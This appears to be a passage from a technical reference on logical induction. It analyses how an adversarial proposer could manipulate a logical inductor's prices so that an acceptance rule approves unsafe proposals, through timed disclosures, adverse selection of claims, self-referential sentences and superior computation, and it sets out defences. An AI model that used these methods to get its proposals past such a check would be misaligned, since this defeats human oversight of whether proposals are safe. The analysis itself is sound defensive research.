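The reasoner faces infinitely many traders, and MarketMaker can handle them only if they are first combined into one. Adding up their orders isn't enough, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains and keep the total below a dollar, hiding the exploitation.

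Budgeter solves this by capping the amount that each trader can lose. Given a budget of b dollars, it reduces the trader's order on day n so that no world plausible on that day puts the trader's total loss above b. For each plausible world W, let A(W) be the part of the budget that remains after gains and losses so far, and let L(W) be the amount that today's order would lose. Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value of

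1 / max(1, L(W)/A(W))

over all the plausible worlds. Suppose, for example, that a trader with a budget of 10 dollars has lost 6 in the worst plausible world and that today's order could lose another 8 there. Only 4 dollars remain, so Budgeter halves the order.

The set of plausible worlds depends on Dₙ, and this is the only place where disclosed results enter LIA's calculation. If a new theorem ruled out the worst world in the example, and the trader had lost at most 1 dollar in all the others, it would have at least 9 dollars left. An order that could lose 8 would then go through in full. A theorem thus moves LIA's prices by changing how much each trader can afford to stake. (The observation and the figures are this reference's own.)

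Budgeter also blocks all of a trader's later trades if the trader had lost b or more in some world that was plausible on an earlier day, even if a theorem has since ruled that world out. A proposer could therefore block a good trader by withholding the theorem that rules out the worlds where it loses until the trader's budget was gone. This doesn't shut the trader's strategy out altogether, because the third part of LIA runs every trader with every possible budget.

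TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one large trader. To list them, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. Each day it runs each program up to its time limit, and records an empty order if the program hasn't produced a valid one. The kth trader in the list joins on day k. TradingFirm adds up every trader's orders at every budget b = 1, 2, 3, ..., weighting those of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. This infinite sum is computable because only n traders have joined by day n, and very large budgets don't restrict what a trader can do.

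The proof that LIA works now takes a few lines. Suppose that trader k exploited LIA's prices. Its possible losses have a limit, so with a large enough budget b, Budgeter would never interfere with it. All the other budgeted traders together can lose at most 2 dollars after weighting, since the sum of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × b over all k and b is 2. Therefore

worth of TradingFirm ≥ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (worth of trader k with budget b) − 2.

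If trader k won without limit, TradingFirm would too. But LIA uses MarketMaker to set prices that keep TradingFirm's total gain below a dollar. So no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA.

An invented example shows how LIA learns. Trader A orders 0.8 − V(φ) shares with weight 1/4, and trader B orders 0.2 − V(φ) shares with weight 1/8. Their weighted orders cancel at a price of 60 cents, where A buys a twentieth of a share and B sells the same amount. If φ turns out to be true, A gains 2 cents, B loses 2 cents and the reasoner loses nothing. If B keeps losing similar bets, its budget runs down and its orders shrink, so prices move closer to what A would pay.

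The argument does not depend on which sentences the deductive process contains or when they arrive, so the existence theorem covers every deductive process that a program can produce. A proposer may disclose the favorable results first, put the important theorem after a million irrelevant implications, or disclose nothing new for ten years. Under each of these policies, LIA satisfies the criterion relative to the resulting deductive process.

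### One known process, or any process at all

As stated, the existence theorem would be true even if each process needed its own sequence of prices, designed with full knowledge of what that process would disclose. A reasoner facing an unknown proposer needs a stronger guarantee, that a single algorithm can take in disclosures as they arrive and satisfy the criterion whatever process they form.

Prices can satisfy the criterion for one process and fail it for another, as an example constructed for this reference shows. Suppose a reasoner ignores its proposer and computes its prices by running LIA on the theorems of Peano arithmetic, in order of proof length. Its prices satisfy the criterion relative to that process. The proposer now discloses that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which ZFC can prove. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so by non-dogmatism the reasoner's price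 for the claim settles below a dollar, perhaps at 90 cents. After the disclosure, a trader that buys one share a day gains about 10 cents a day without limit, so the prices fail the criterion relative to the proposer's disclosures.

LIA does have the stronger property. Its calculation on day n uses D₁ to Dₙ but nothing later, so it can run alongside a proposer without any information about the proposer's plans.

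The distinction came up in an online discussion of the 2016 paper, after one participant raised a puzzle about the limiting prices P∞. These are the best prices the reasoner will ever have, yet a reasoner that announced them on the first day and never changed them would fail the criterion, because some trader could exploit it. A researcher who replied found this odd but not damaging, and described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. For a single deductive process, the weaker criterion admits more reasoners than the original. According to the researcher, the two criteria admit the same algorithms when an algorithm must succeed for every deductive process. The extra reasoners are therefore those fitted to a process known in advance, which do not need to learn.

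The writer of the reply also argued that the 2016 paper should have made this universal version its main definition, since universality is what makes the method interesting. The writer was recalling the equivalence from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions, so it is less well established than a published theorem. The case for requiring universality against an unknown proposer does not depend on the equivalence.

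Another forum post, on representing logical inductors as markets, shows how much freedom the criterion leaves when the process is fixed. A market can exactly reproduce any prices that satisfy the criterion if it contains all the efficient traders and one extra trader that always takes the other side of their combined bets. The efficient traders' winnings have an upper limit, so the extra trader can cover its losses from a finite budget. Nothing restricts the information built into this extra trader, so in a market designed for one process, it could contain the answers from the start.

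### A proposer that watches the prices

Universality is necessary against an adaptive proposer. The proposer's disclosures depend on the prices, so we cannot fix the deductive process first and then find prices to suit it.

With LIA, the reasoner and the proposer can take turns. The reasoner computes P₁ from D₁, the proposer reads P₁ and chooses D₂, the reasoner computes P₂ from D₁ and D₂, and so on. Anything the proposer discloses after seeing a day's prices counts as part of the next day's disclosures. If the proposer follows a program, that program and LIA together form a larger program that produces the sequence D₁, D₂, D₃, .... This is not circular, because each step uses only earlier steps. The sequence is therefore a deductive process, and LIA satisfies the criterion relative to it. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss adaptive proposers, and this argument is this reference's own.

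The definition of a deductive process sets no limit on computing time, so between days the proposer may run its own copy of LIA, test millions of possible disclosures and pick the one that moves the price furthest. Suppose it proves "x implies y" for some suitable y whenever the price of x is above 60 cents, and "not-x implies y" whenever the price is below 40 cents. This could keep the Bayesian reasoner of the previous section moving back and forth forever. Against LIA, every full swing from below 40 to above 60 cents would earn the buy-low, sell-high trader at least 20 cents, so there can be only finitely many swings, although the proposer can still choose when they happen.

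### Disclosures that no program can predict

A proposer that tosses coins, passes on measurements or relays what people tell it may make a sequence of disclosures that no program could generate. The original definition of a deductive process excludes such sequences. LIA could still run, because it needs only the results disclosed so far, and the trader in the convergence proof could still trade, because its trades depend only on prices.

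In the original definition, a trader does not see the disclosures directly. If the deductive process is computable, a trader can include a copy of its program and eventually work out what has been disclosed. Other traders could not do this if the disclosures were random, because there would be no such program to copy.

To see why this weakens the guarantee, consider an example made up for this report. A sensor reports one random bit a day, and a reasoner still prices yesterday's bit at 50 cents after the sensor has reported it. A trader that can see the reports gains 50 cents a day at no risk, but one that cannot see them has no basis for choosing whether to buy or sell. The reasoner's slowness therefore counts as a violation only if traders can see the reports.

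A short forum post proposed amending the definition to let traders see the disclosures. On day n, the trader reads everything the deductive process had output by day n − 1 and then writes its order, which may still depend continuously on prices. An efficiently computable trader may take time polynomial in n plus the total length of the disclosed sentences, so it always has time to read them.

The post also uses the example of a sensor. It adds a symbol S to the formal language, with S(n) true if the nth bit from the sensor is a 1. On day n, the deductive process outputs either S(n) or "not S(n)". It can also report a growing batch of bits each day. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others are random. A trader that has seen the first bit of a pair can bet on the second, so the reasoner must learn the pattern even though it cannot predict the random bits.

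Nobody appears to have published a full proof for the amended version. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that LIA could learn to predict the bits of a webcam image and leave the idea for later work. The forum post says that there is an obvious way to adapt the definition of exploitation and the algorithm, and that the adapted algorithm satisfies the criterion, but it does not carry this out.

The original proof still seems to work after this change, based on a check made for this report. MarketMaker needs the day's order to be a continuous function of prices, but it does not matter whether the trader read the disclosures before writing it. Budgeter already uses Dₙ. TradingFirm can list programs that read the disclosures as well as those that don't, with time limits that allow for the extra reading. The argument about weighted sums then holds for each sequence of disclosures separately, whether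 or not a program could have produced it. The reasoner's prices would be computable from the day number and the disclosures together, but no longer from the day number alone. If this sketch of the proof is right, the guarantee extends to random and human proposers, but the details still need to be written out.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives complete proofs for a related problem, in which a forecaster predicts a sequence of observations and gamblers bet against it. The gamblers see the forecasts and all past observations. Kosoy shows that for any list of gamblers, even an infinite one, some forecaster prevents every gambler with a finite budget from making an infinite profit. As in LIA, the proof finds prices at which the gamblers' combined bets cannot gain.

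Kosoy then uses these gamblers to show that a forecaster can learn an incomplete model, which describes only some features of the observations. For example, a model might specify only that every second observation repeats the one before. If the model is correct and on the forecaster's list, the forecasts converge to it with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the other observations in response to the forecasts, much as an adaptive proposer does. But Kosoy's forecaster predicts observations, not theorems, and the paper ignores computing time, so it has no counterpart to an efficiently computable trader. The result makes the amended definition more credible but doesn't prove that LIA satisfies it.

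*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) obtains a similar result with an explicit limit on the errors. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over all programs that might have generated it, giving more weight to simpler ones. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it if no program generates the other bits. Kusum's predictor uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what randomised programs will do, even programs that use the device themselves.

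This access lets the predictor consider hypotheses that refer to its own forecasts. One of them follows the copying rule on every second bit and adopts the predictor's own probabilities on the rest. The two can differ only on the bits that the rule covers. Kusum proves that on every sequence, whoever chose it, the total of

log (probability the hypothesis gave the actual bit / probability the predictor gave it)

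is at most (K + C) × log 2. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that states the hypothesis in terms of the predictor's forecasts, and C is a constant. Suppose that the rule always holds. Each time the predictor gives the correct copied bit a probability of only 1/2, it adds log 2 to the total, so it can do this at most K + C times (the count is this reference's own reading of the bound).

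The same reasoning covers a task in which an adversary chooses the questions and a computable rule fixes the answers. This is close to the position of a reasoner with an untrusted proposer. However, the task supplies an answer after every question, and the oracle cannot be built. A program can at best approach the oracle's answers through a series of guesses, with no general way to tell how soon the guesses become reliable.

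## How large and how lasting can the reasoner's errors be?

LIA satisfies the criterion whatever the proposer discloses. The criterion does not specify how much a trader can win, but the weights that TradingFirm gives its traders in LIA's construction imply a definite limit for each one.

### The most that one trader can win

TradingFirm counts the orders of trader k with budget b at a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Garrabrant and colleagues use these weights to prove that no trader wins without limit, and they do not go on to work out a figure. The same inequality gives one. (That derivation is this reference's own, and so are all the figures and worked examples in this section.)

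Let G be the net worth of trader k with budget b, on any day and in any world plausible on that day. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below 1 dollar. The other budgeted traders together lose at most 2 dollars after weighting. The trader's weighted winnings can be no larger than these two sums together, so

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × G < 1 + 2, and therefore G < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

For k = 20 and b = 1, the limit is 6,291,456 dollars. It is so high because the firm buys only 1/2,097,152 of a share for every share the trader orders, so the trader's six million dollars would come to 3 dollars in the firm's accounts. The limit is also loose by about a factor of two, since the firm runs the same trader at every larger budget too.

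Each extra dollar of budget doubles the limit, and a proposer can increase the budget a trader needs by delaying a result. The trader in the "1 + 1 = 2" example, which had $49.50 at risk before the proof arrived, would need a budget of $50. For k = 20, that raises the limit to more than $10²¹. A trader that bought one share and waited for the proof would need a budget of only $1 but would earn nothing while it waited.

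### How many swings the limit allows

Suppose that from day 20, when trader 20 joins the firm, the price of φ keeps jumping between 40 and 60 cents. A trader that buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents per swing. A limit of 6,291,456 dollars therefore allows about 31 million swings.

A trader that reinvests its winnings reaches the limit much sooner. It starts with 1 dollar and repeatedly spends all its money on shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, which multiplies its money by 1.5 each time.

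| Swings | Winnings with one share at a time (dollars) | Winnings when reinvested (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 57 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3,324 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 191,750 |
| 38 | 7.60 | 4,914,369 |
| 39 | 7.80 | 7,371,554 |

The 39th swing would take the reinvesting trader over the limit, so at most 38 can occur. This trader's money grows exponentially, which limits the number of swings to about 1.7 × k + 4. The one-share trader earns the same amount each time, so it needs millions of swings to reach a sum as large as 2²¹. LIA has to withstand both traders, so the smaller number applies if they are equally early in the list.

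The reinvesting trader must keep some of its money in reserve. Budgeter permanently stops a trader once its net worth in some plausible world has fallen to −b, so a trader that spent its whole dollar could never sell the shares it bought. If it holds back 1 per cent of its money each time, the number of swings is still 38.

Swings near certainty are easier to bet against. Suppose the price moves between 98 and 99.5 cents, crossing an acceptance threshold of 99 per cent each time. A trader that sells at 99.5 cents risks half a cent a share and gains 1.5 cents when it buys back at 98, so it quadruples its money. For k = 20, that allows 11 swings. This limit does little to protect an acceptance rule, since the proposer needs the price to cross the threshold only once.

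### Why twentieth place is generous

The number k is a trader's place in a list that pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If the list is ordered by program length, shortest first, places 15 to 30 belong to the four-bit programs. A four-bit program is probably too short to describe both a sentence about a proposal's safety and a rule for trading it.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so k can grow exponentially with program length, and the limit on winnings grows exponentially with k. A 30-bit program comes after about a billion others, and the limit on its winnings has more than 300 million digits. Even if the program reinvests its winnings, the limit allows nearly two billion swings between 40 and 60 cents. The program also doesn't join the firm until about day one billion, and anything it could have won before then doesn't count. A 100-bit program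 joins on about day 10³⁰.

Some of this comes from choices LIA's designer could change. The proof requires only that every efficiently computable trader appear somewhere in the list. A designer who cared about one sentence could put the reinvesting trader for that sentence first, with k = 1 and b = 1. Its limit would then be 12 dollars, which allows six swings. But only a few traders can be near the front of the list, much as Eisenstat's prior can give only a few sentences a high chance of being drawn.

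The weights could also fall more slowly. If trader k had weight 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2⁻ᵏ, the weights would still add up to 1 and the proof would still work. The limit would become 3 × k(k + 1) × 2ᵇ dollars. For k = 20 and b = 1, that is 2,520 dollars, or 19 swings for the reinvesting trader. If a trader's program and time limit take 1,000 bits to write down, the new weights would allow about 3,400 swings, whereas the original weights allow more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the new weights, the number of swings allowed grows in proportion to program length, like Kusum's limit on the errors of a predictor with a reflective oracle.

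The late start is harder to remove. LIA could admit all programs of up to n bits by day n, so that a 1,000-bit trader would join on day 1,000 instead of day 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But the reasoner would then have to run about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs on that day, so the trader would still join only after a very long computation.

### Learning without a deadline

Limiting the number of price swings does not limit how long the errors can last, because the proposer chooses when the swings happen. If a price stays fixed at a wrong value, the reasoner loses nothing until evidence that bears on it is disclosed.

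Most of the theorems about logical inductors share this weakness, because they are asymptotic: they describe what happens after some day N without limiting how late N is. Garrabrant and colleagues define learning "in a timely manner" in this way. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... and target probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, ..., both of which a program can write out in polynomial time. The reasoner assigns the targets in a timely manner if, for every error ε > 0, there is a day N such that

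|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

"Timely" means that the reasoner has a good price for the nth sentence by day n, which may be long before anyone can prove it. The reasoner may still take a long time to learn to do this.

The best-known example is provability induction. If every φₙ is a theorem, the price of φₙ on day n approaches a dollar, however long the proofs are. In the proof, a trader buys a share whenever the day's sentence costs less than 1 − ε, then waits for the deductive process to confirm that sentence before buying again. With ε = 0.1, k = 20 and reinvested winnings, the trader can make about 148 such purchases. Suppose the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ days to confirm. A share bought on day 20 pays out on day 1,048,576, and the trader's next share pays out on about day 2^1,048,576. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders could profit faster. But by day one million the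 deductive process has confirmed only the first 19 sentences, so every trader has little evidence to use.

Could a better algorithm come with a deadline? Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor over a theory that can represent computations has one that a program can calculate. Suppose there were a program that took any sentence φ and any ε and named a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then settle whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

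- Look for a proof of φ. If φ is a theorem, this search succeeds.
- Look for an ε and a day past the deadline on which φ still costs 1 − ε or less. If φ is not a theorem, this search succeeds, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below a dollar.

Exactly one of the searches would succeed, so the program would decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

The obstacle is the wait for the proof. Once the proposer has disclosed φ, LIA's price does have a calculable deadline, provided that traders can read the disclosures, as in the amended definition. Consider a trader that, on each day n after it has seen φ disclosed, orders 2ⁿ × (1 − Pₙ(φ)) shares. It cannot lose in any plausible world, so Budgeter lets the order through however large it is. On day n it gains 2ⁿ × (1 − Pₙ(φ))² dollars, and with b = 1 the limit on its winnings gives

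(1 − Pₙ(φ))² < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹⁻ⁿ.

For k = 20, the price is within a cent of a dollar from day 36, or from the day after disclosure if that is later. The largest possible error then halves every two days. A realistic trader has a far larger k, so the deadline comes far later, but it no longer depends on how hard the theorem was to prove. Selling limits the error on a refuted sentence in the same way. A proposer can therefore prolong errors at will only on claims that nothing disclosed so far has settled.

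### What faster learning would cost

Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time for LIA. The running time depends heavily on the sequence in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices, and they chose their definitions for clarity, not speed. If the firm's order involves 50 sentences, MarketMaker may have to check 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of truth values for each list of prices it tries. With only 100 possible prices per sentence, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such lists.

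They expect a trade-off in any logical inductor between the computing time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, and they leave its size as an open question. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a forum post, shows that a rate measured in days means little by itself. If we consult a logical inductor only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth consultation on day 2^(2ⁿ), its prices on those days satisfy a stronger criterion, which also covers traders whose running time grows exponentially with n. This is because the reasoner has far more time to compute between consultations. A reasoner that meets the stronger criterion on the sparse days is not necessarily a logical inductor, since its prices on the days in between may never converge. A proposer that chose when to ask for a verdict could ask on one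 of the days in between.

As far as the literature up to September 2026 shows, later work has not produced a rate for ordinary logical inductors. *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1 (2016)* asks for a method of managing uncertainty, with provable guarantees, on a machine with exactly 1 gigabyte of memory, a 1-gigahertz processor and 1 terabyte of disk. The method could not rely on a much larger computer to find the right program first. *Bounded oracle induction* describes a variant with explicit functions for the traders' running time and for how far ahead the reasoner looks on each turn. These functions limit the work done per turn, not the number of turns before the reasoner learns something.

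*variations of the garrabrant inductor* suggests that a designer might speed LIA up by running the traders on one chosen sentence first, and then on other sentences in proportion to their influence on its price. The paper says that any gain in speed would probably be difficult to prove, and it leaves open whether the idea would work in practice.

Levine poses a comparable problem about explicit constants for Löb's theorem, the result in logic behind programs that cooperate once they can prove that the other side will. Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might need if its hypothesis has a proof of k symbols. A polynomial answer with explicit constants would, in Levine's words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Without a similar result for logical induction, no one can say how long a reasoner must run before its prices are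 trustworthy.

### When the proposer moves on to fresh claims

The price of every sentence converges, but *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that the prices cannot all reach their limits by a common date. Suppose they did, and take an endless sequence of bits that the theory leaves entirely undecided. Consider the claims "the first bit is 0", "the first two bits are 01", and so on. The limiting prices are coherent, so the prices of the two ways of continuing a string add up to the price of the string, and the cheaper continuation costs at most half as much. A trader who always chose the cheaper continuation could buy one share in each successive claim for at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 dollars and so on, spending at most 1 dollar altogether. In the world where all these claims are true, every share is worth a dollar and the trader's wealth grows without limit. A logical inductor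 cannot be exploited in this way, so it can never finish revising its prices.

On any given day, LIA gives a nonzero price only to sentences that appear in the firm's order for that day, which leaves out most sentences. If no trader has bet on a claim yet, both the claim and its negation have a price of zero. A new proposal would therefore fail the rule "accept if the price of 'this proposal is safe' exceeds 99 cents" but pass the rule "accept unless the price of 'this proposal is unsafe' exceeds 1 cent", even though the reasoner has not considered it at all.

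A proposer could thus mislead the reasoner about one claim, let that price settle, and move on to the next. The limit on swings does not prevent this, because a trader that trades only on the hundredth claim has its own place in the list and its own allowance of errors. The sum of these allowances over infinitely many claims has no limit.

If a single fast program can list the claims in advance, one trader can bet on all of them, and the reasoner must learn from the earlier ones. This is the content of the preemptive learning theorem. For any sequence of sentences that a program can list in polynomial time,

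lim sup Pₙ(φₙ) = lim sup (the lowest price of φₙ from day n onward),

where the lim sup of a sequence is the highest level that it keeps returning to or approaching. A matching equation relates the lowest level that Pₙ(φₙ) keeps approaching to the highest later prices.

Suppose the proposer has a trick that lifts the price of each new claim to 90 cents on the day it appears, and the price later sinks to 20 cents as more results come out. The right-hand side is then at most 20 cents, so the left-hand side must be too. This means that after some day N, the reasoner prices each new claim at little more than 20 cents on the day it appears. Otherwise, a trader could keep selling at 90 cents and buying back at 20. The theorem does not require the deductive process to prove or refute any of the claims, because the trader profits from the change in price alone.

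A related theorem, persistence of knowledge, covers prices after day n. If the limiting prices of the claims follow a pattern that a program can calculate in polynomial time, the reasoner learns to keep the price of φₙ close to that pattern on day n and every later day. A proposer trying to cause a large temporary swing in the price of each new claim in such a sequence would eventually fail.

The trick can still work many times before that. A trader that sells at 90 cents risks 10 cents a share and gains 70 when it buys back at 20. Each round therefore multiplies its money by eight, and k = 20 leaves room for seven rounds. But a round lasts until the price comes down. If the proposer makes a thousand claims before the first correction, the trader must divide its money among them or ignore most of them, and all thousand can be mispriced within one round. The theorem also compares the reasoner's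 prices only with its own later prices. If the proposer withholds the results that would have lowered the price from 90 cents, there is no later correction for the reasoner to anticipate.

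## What if the proposer also picks the claims to be judged?

A reasoner's prices can be accurate on the whole and still lead it to a bad decision every day, if somebody else chooses which claims it acts on. Suppose that each day brings 1,000 new claims of the form "this proposal is safe". The reasoner prices every one at 99 cents, and 10 of them are false. The prices are well calibrated, since 99 per cent of the claims priced at 99 cents are true. An acceptance rule with a threshold of 98 per cent would accept any of them. If a lottery picked the day's claim, the rule would be wrong about once in a hundred days. But a proposer that can tell the false claims from the true ones submits only false ones, and then the rule is wrong every time. (This example is this reference's own, as is all the worked analysis in this section that no source is named for.)

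Economists call this adverse selection. People who know they are ill are more eager than others to buy health insurance at the average premium, so the insurer's customers are sicker than the population. The insurer can therefore lose money even if it knows the population's average cost of illness exactly.

The proposer does not need perfect knowledge. Suppose it has a test that flags every false claim but also some true ones, and it submits whatever the test flags.

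| Share of true claims flagged by mistake | True claims flagged per day, on average | Share of submitted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 990 | 1% |
| 10% | 99 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 50.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 91.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

Even if the test is wrong about only one true claim in a hundred, the acceptance rule is no better than a coin toss. The reasoner's prices are the same in every row.

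### Which selections the theorems cover

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices have no lasting bias that a fast method could detect. Their theorems cover any list of claims that a program can write out in polynomial time, as long as the background theory proves or refutes each claim. A rule selects claims from the list by giving the nth claim a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity so that the rule never stops selecting. The weights may depend on the reasoner's prices up to day n, provided that they vary continuously with those prices and that a fast program can write out the formula for them. For every such rule, the average gap between price and truth among the selected claims keeps returning to zero, and if the average converges, its limit is zero.

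This covers many proposers. One might submit the claims the reasoner is most confident about, the claims whose price has risen fastest, or claims that mention prime numbers. If any of these rules reliably picked out overpriced claims, a trader could use the same rule to sell them. A proposer therefore gains no lasting advantage just from watching prices and reacting smoothly to them.

Smoothness matters because a rule with a sharp price cutoff can end up accepting only false sentences. Let χₙ be a variant of the earlier sentence χ, true if and only if its own price on day n is below 99 cents. The prices of these sentences approach 99 cents, because traders could otherwise profit by buying below that level or selling above it. By the theorem on bias, about 99 per cent of the sentences are then true in the long run, if the proportion settles. But a rule that accepts at 99 cents or more accepts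 χₙ only on the days when χₙ is false. The continuous selection rules in the theorems can't separate those days from the others, because the price may be slightly above 99 cents on one day and slightly below on the next.

The proposer needs hardly any computing power for this, only a way to write claims about the reasoner's prices. A designer could refuse to consider such claims, but that would be awkward if a proposal's safety depends on how the reasoner responds to it.

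### Claims that look random

Most overpriced claims don't refer to their own prices. They are overpriced because no fast method can tell them from the true claims around them. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise with a definition of pseudorandomness that depends on the reasoner's resources. Their example uses the Ackermann function, Ack, which grows extraordinarily fast: Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Take the sentences

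"the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3, ....

Each sentence is short, and a long enough computation would settle it. But nobody knows a fast program that can predict the digits, and so which sentences are true. Provability induction covers only lists made up entirely of theorems or entirely of refutable sentences, so it does not apply here.

Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, over a given set of selection rules, if every rule in the set satisfies

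(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

Under this definition, the proportion of true claims among those chosen tends to the same number p, whichever rule in the set chooses them. Claims about the tosses of a weighted coin would meet the definition with probability 1.

The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies applies to sequences that a program can write out in polynomial time. If such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over all the selection rules described above, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If fast methods can't predict the Ackermann digits of π, the reasoner comes to price each new "is a 7" sentence at about 10 cents, long before anyone can compute the digit.

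To prove it, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose the price keeps dropping below p by some fixed margin and describe a trader that buys whenever it does. The trader's purchases are themselves a selection rule, so a fraction p of its shares pay out in the long run. If it buys "is a 7" at 7 cents, it makes an average of 3 cents a share.

Like the trader in the convergence proof, this one never holds more than one share in total across the claims that are still open. Checking whether an old claim is still open may take too long, so the trader stops each check after a preset number of steps that grows with n, and treats the claim as open if the check hasn't finished. It may therefore wait longer than necessary before buying again, but it eventually recognises every settled claim.

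The 1,000 claims in the opening example could be of this kind. Each could state that a particular pair of neighboring digits of π is not 77, with the day's claims covering the 1,000 separate pairs that start at position Ack(n, n). If the digits look random to every fast method, then by the theorem each price comes close to 99 cents, and an average of 10 claims a day are false. No reasoner with these resources could do better, because 99 cents is the right price for someone who can't compute the digits. A proposer that can compute them submits only the false claims.

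### A proposer that can compute more than the traders

The claims that this proposer submits also form a sequence, and all of them are false. By provability induction, their prices would go to zero if a fast program could list them. But a program would have to compute the digits to determine which claim the proposer will submit on day n. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this sequence, and a trader would have to find the false claims before it could sell only those.

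A proposer could also have this advantage without being faster, by building claims from numbers it already knows. It could multiply two large random primes, publish the product, and claim that the smaller prime doesn't end in 777. Large primes are spread about evenly over the 400 three-digit endings they can have, so a reasoner that cannot factor the product should price the claim at 99.75 cents. By discarding pairs until the smaller prime ends in 777, the proposer can produce as many false claims as it likes on an ordinary computer.

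A forum post, *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, shows how the reasoner might make up the difference with more computing power of its own. For a sequence of claims whose truth a program can determine in time f(n), where f may grow very fast, the reasoner runs LIA as usual, but with all the traders whose running time is polynomial in f(n) instead of in n. These include all the ordinary traders, so the result still satisfies the original criterion. They also include traders that can work out which claims are true, so the prices of the true claims approach a dollar and those of the false ones approach zero.

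The criterion therefore permits both a reasoner that prices all 1,000 claims at 99 cents and one that identifies the 10 false claims. The second is safe from a proposer that needs time f(n), but it has to run traders that take at least that long, and a proposer with more time can move on to harder claims. For this protection, the designer needs a limit on the proposer's computing power and the resources to run a reasoner that exceeds it.

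*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover then picks which subclaim to argue about further. With only somewhat more computation than the prover, the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The prover therefore cannot, on average, pick a subclaim on which the estimator is badly wrong.

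A logical inductor gives no such assurance against a proposer that can out-compute its traders. The result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also has conditions that a reasoner may not be able to meet. They first fix the prover's strategy, then build the estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself. An estimator can also make a correct argument fail by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims, so an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities.

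### Pricing the proposer's record

Someone who knows nothing about π can still notice that the proposer's last fifty claims all turned out to be false. A reasoner can use this kind of evidence by assigning a probability to the sentence qₙ, "the claim proposed on day n is true".

A fast program can write qₙ down even if it can't compute which claim the proposer will choose. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, writing the sentence "f(3) > 4" requires only the definition of f, not the value of f(3). If the proposer follows a program f that outputs the number of its chosen claim, then qₙ is the sentence "claim number f(n) on the list for day n is true". The claims must share a form, such as statements about digits of π, because arithmetic has no single formula that expresses the truth of every arithmetical sentence.

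The sequence q₁, q₂, q₃, ... therefore meets the condition that the submitted claims did not meet. If the proposer submits only false claims, every qₙ is refutable, and by provability induction the price of qₙ on day n approaches zero as n grows.

If the reasoner learns whether each claim is true before the next one arrives, LIA's limit on a trader's winnings shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a trader sells qₙ every day and reinvests its gains. When the price is 99 cents, it risks 1 cent a share to gain 99, so each false claim multiplies its money by 100. If the trader is twentieth in LIA's list and has a budget of 1 dollar, its winnings must stay below the earlier figure of 6,291,456 dollars.

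| Price of qₙ | Trader's money multiplied by | Most false claims possible at this price or above |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | 100 | 3 |
| 90 cents | 10 | 6 |
| 50 cents | 2 | 22 |
| 10 cents | 1.11 | 148 |

As with the limits on price swings, the count starts only when the trader joins, and placing the trader twentieth is optimistic. Late feedback slows learning, but the price still eventually falls toward zero if the deductive process is complete.

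### From the record to the specific claim

The acceptance rule uses the price of the particular claim the proposer submitted, not the price of qₙ. Say that claim is number 417, and its price may still be 99 cents. Suppose the deductive process records that claim 417 is the day's proposal. Then claim 417 and qₙ have the same truth value in every plausible world. If qₙ costs 2 cents, a trader can sell a share of claim 417 for 99 cents, buy a share of qₙ for 2, and keep 97 cents whatever the digits of π turn out to be. A trader could repeat this with every new proposal, so the two prices must converge.

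This works only if the traders can see the proposal, because a fast trader could not work out the number 417 for itself. The amended definition allows this by letting traders read disclosures. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that a trader can correct a price without understanding the sentence, so here its whole strategy could be to sell whatever this proposer submits.

The proposer must also commit to a claim before the reasoner sets a new price, and the acceptance rule must use that new price. Traders see each disclosure a day late, so the reasoner has to wait until the day after the submission to set the price. If the rule used a price from before the submission, the proposer could still choose any claim priced at 99 cents, however bad the proposer's record.

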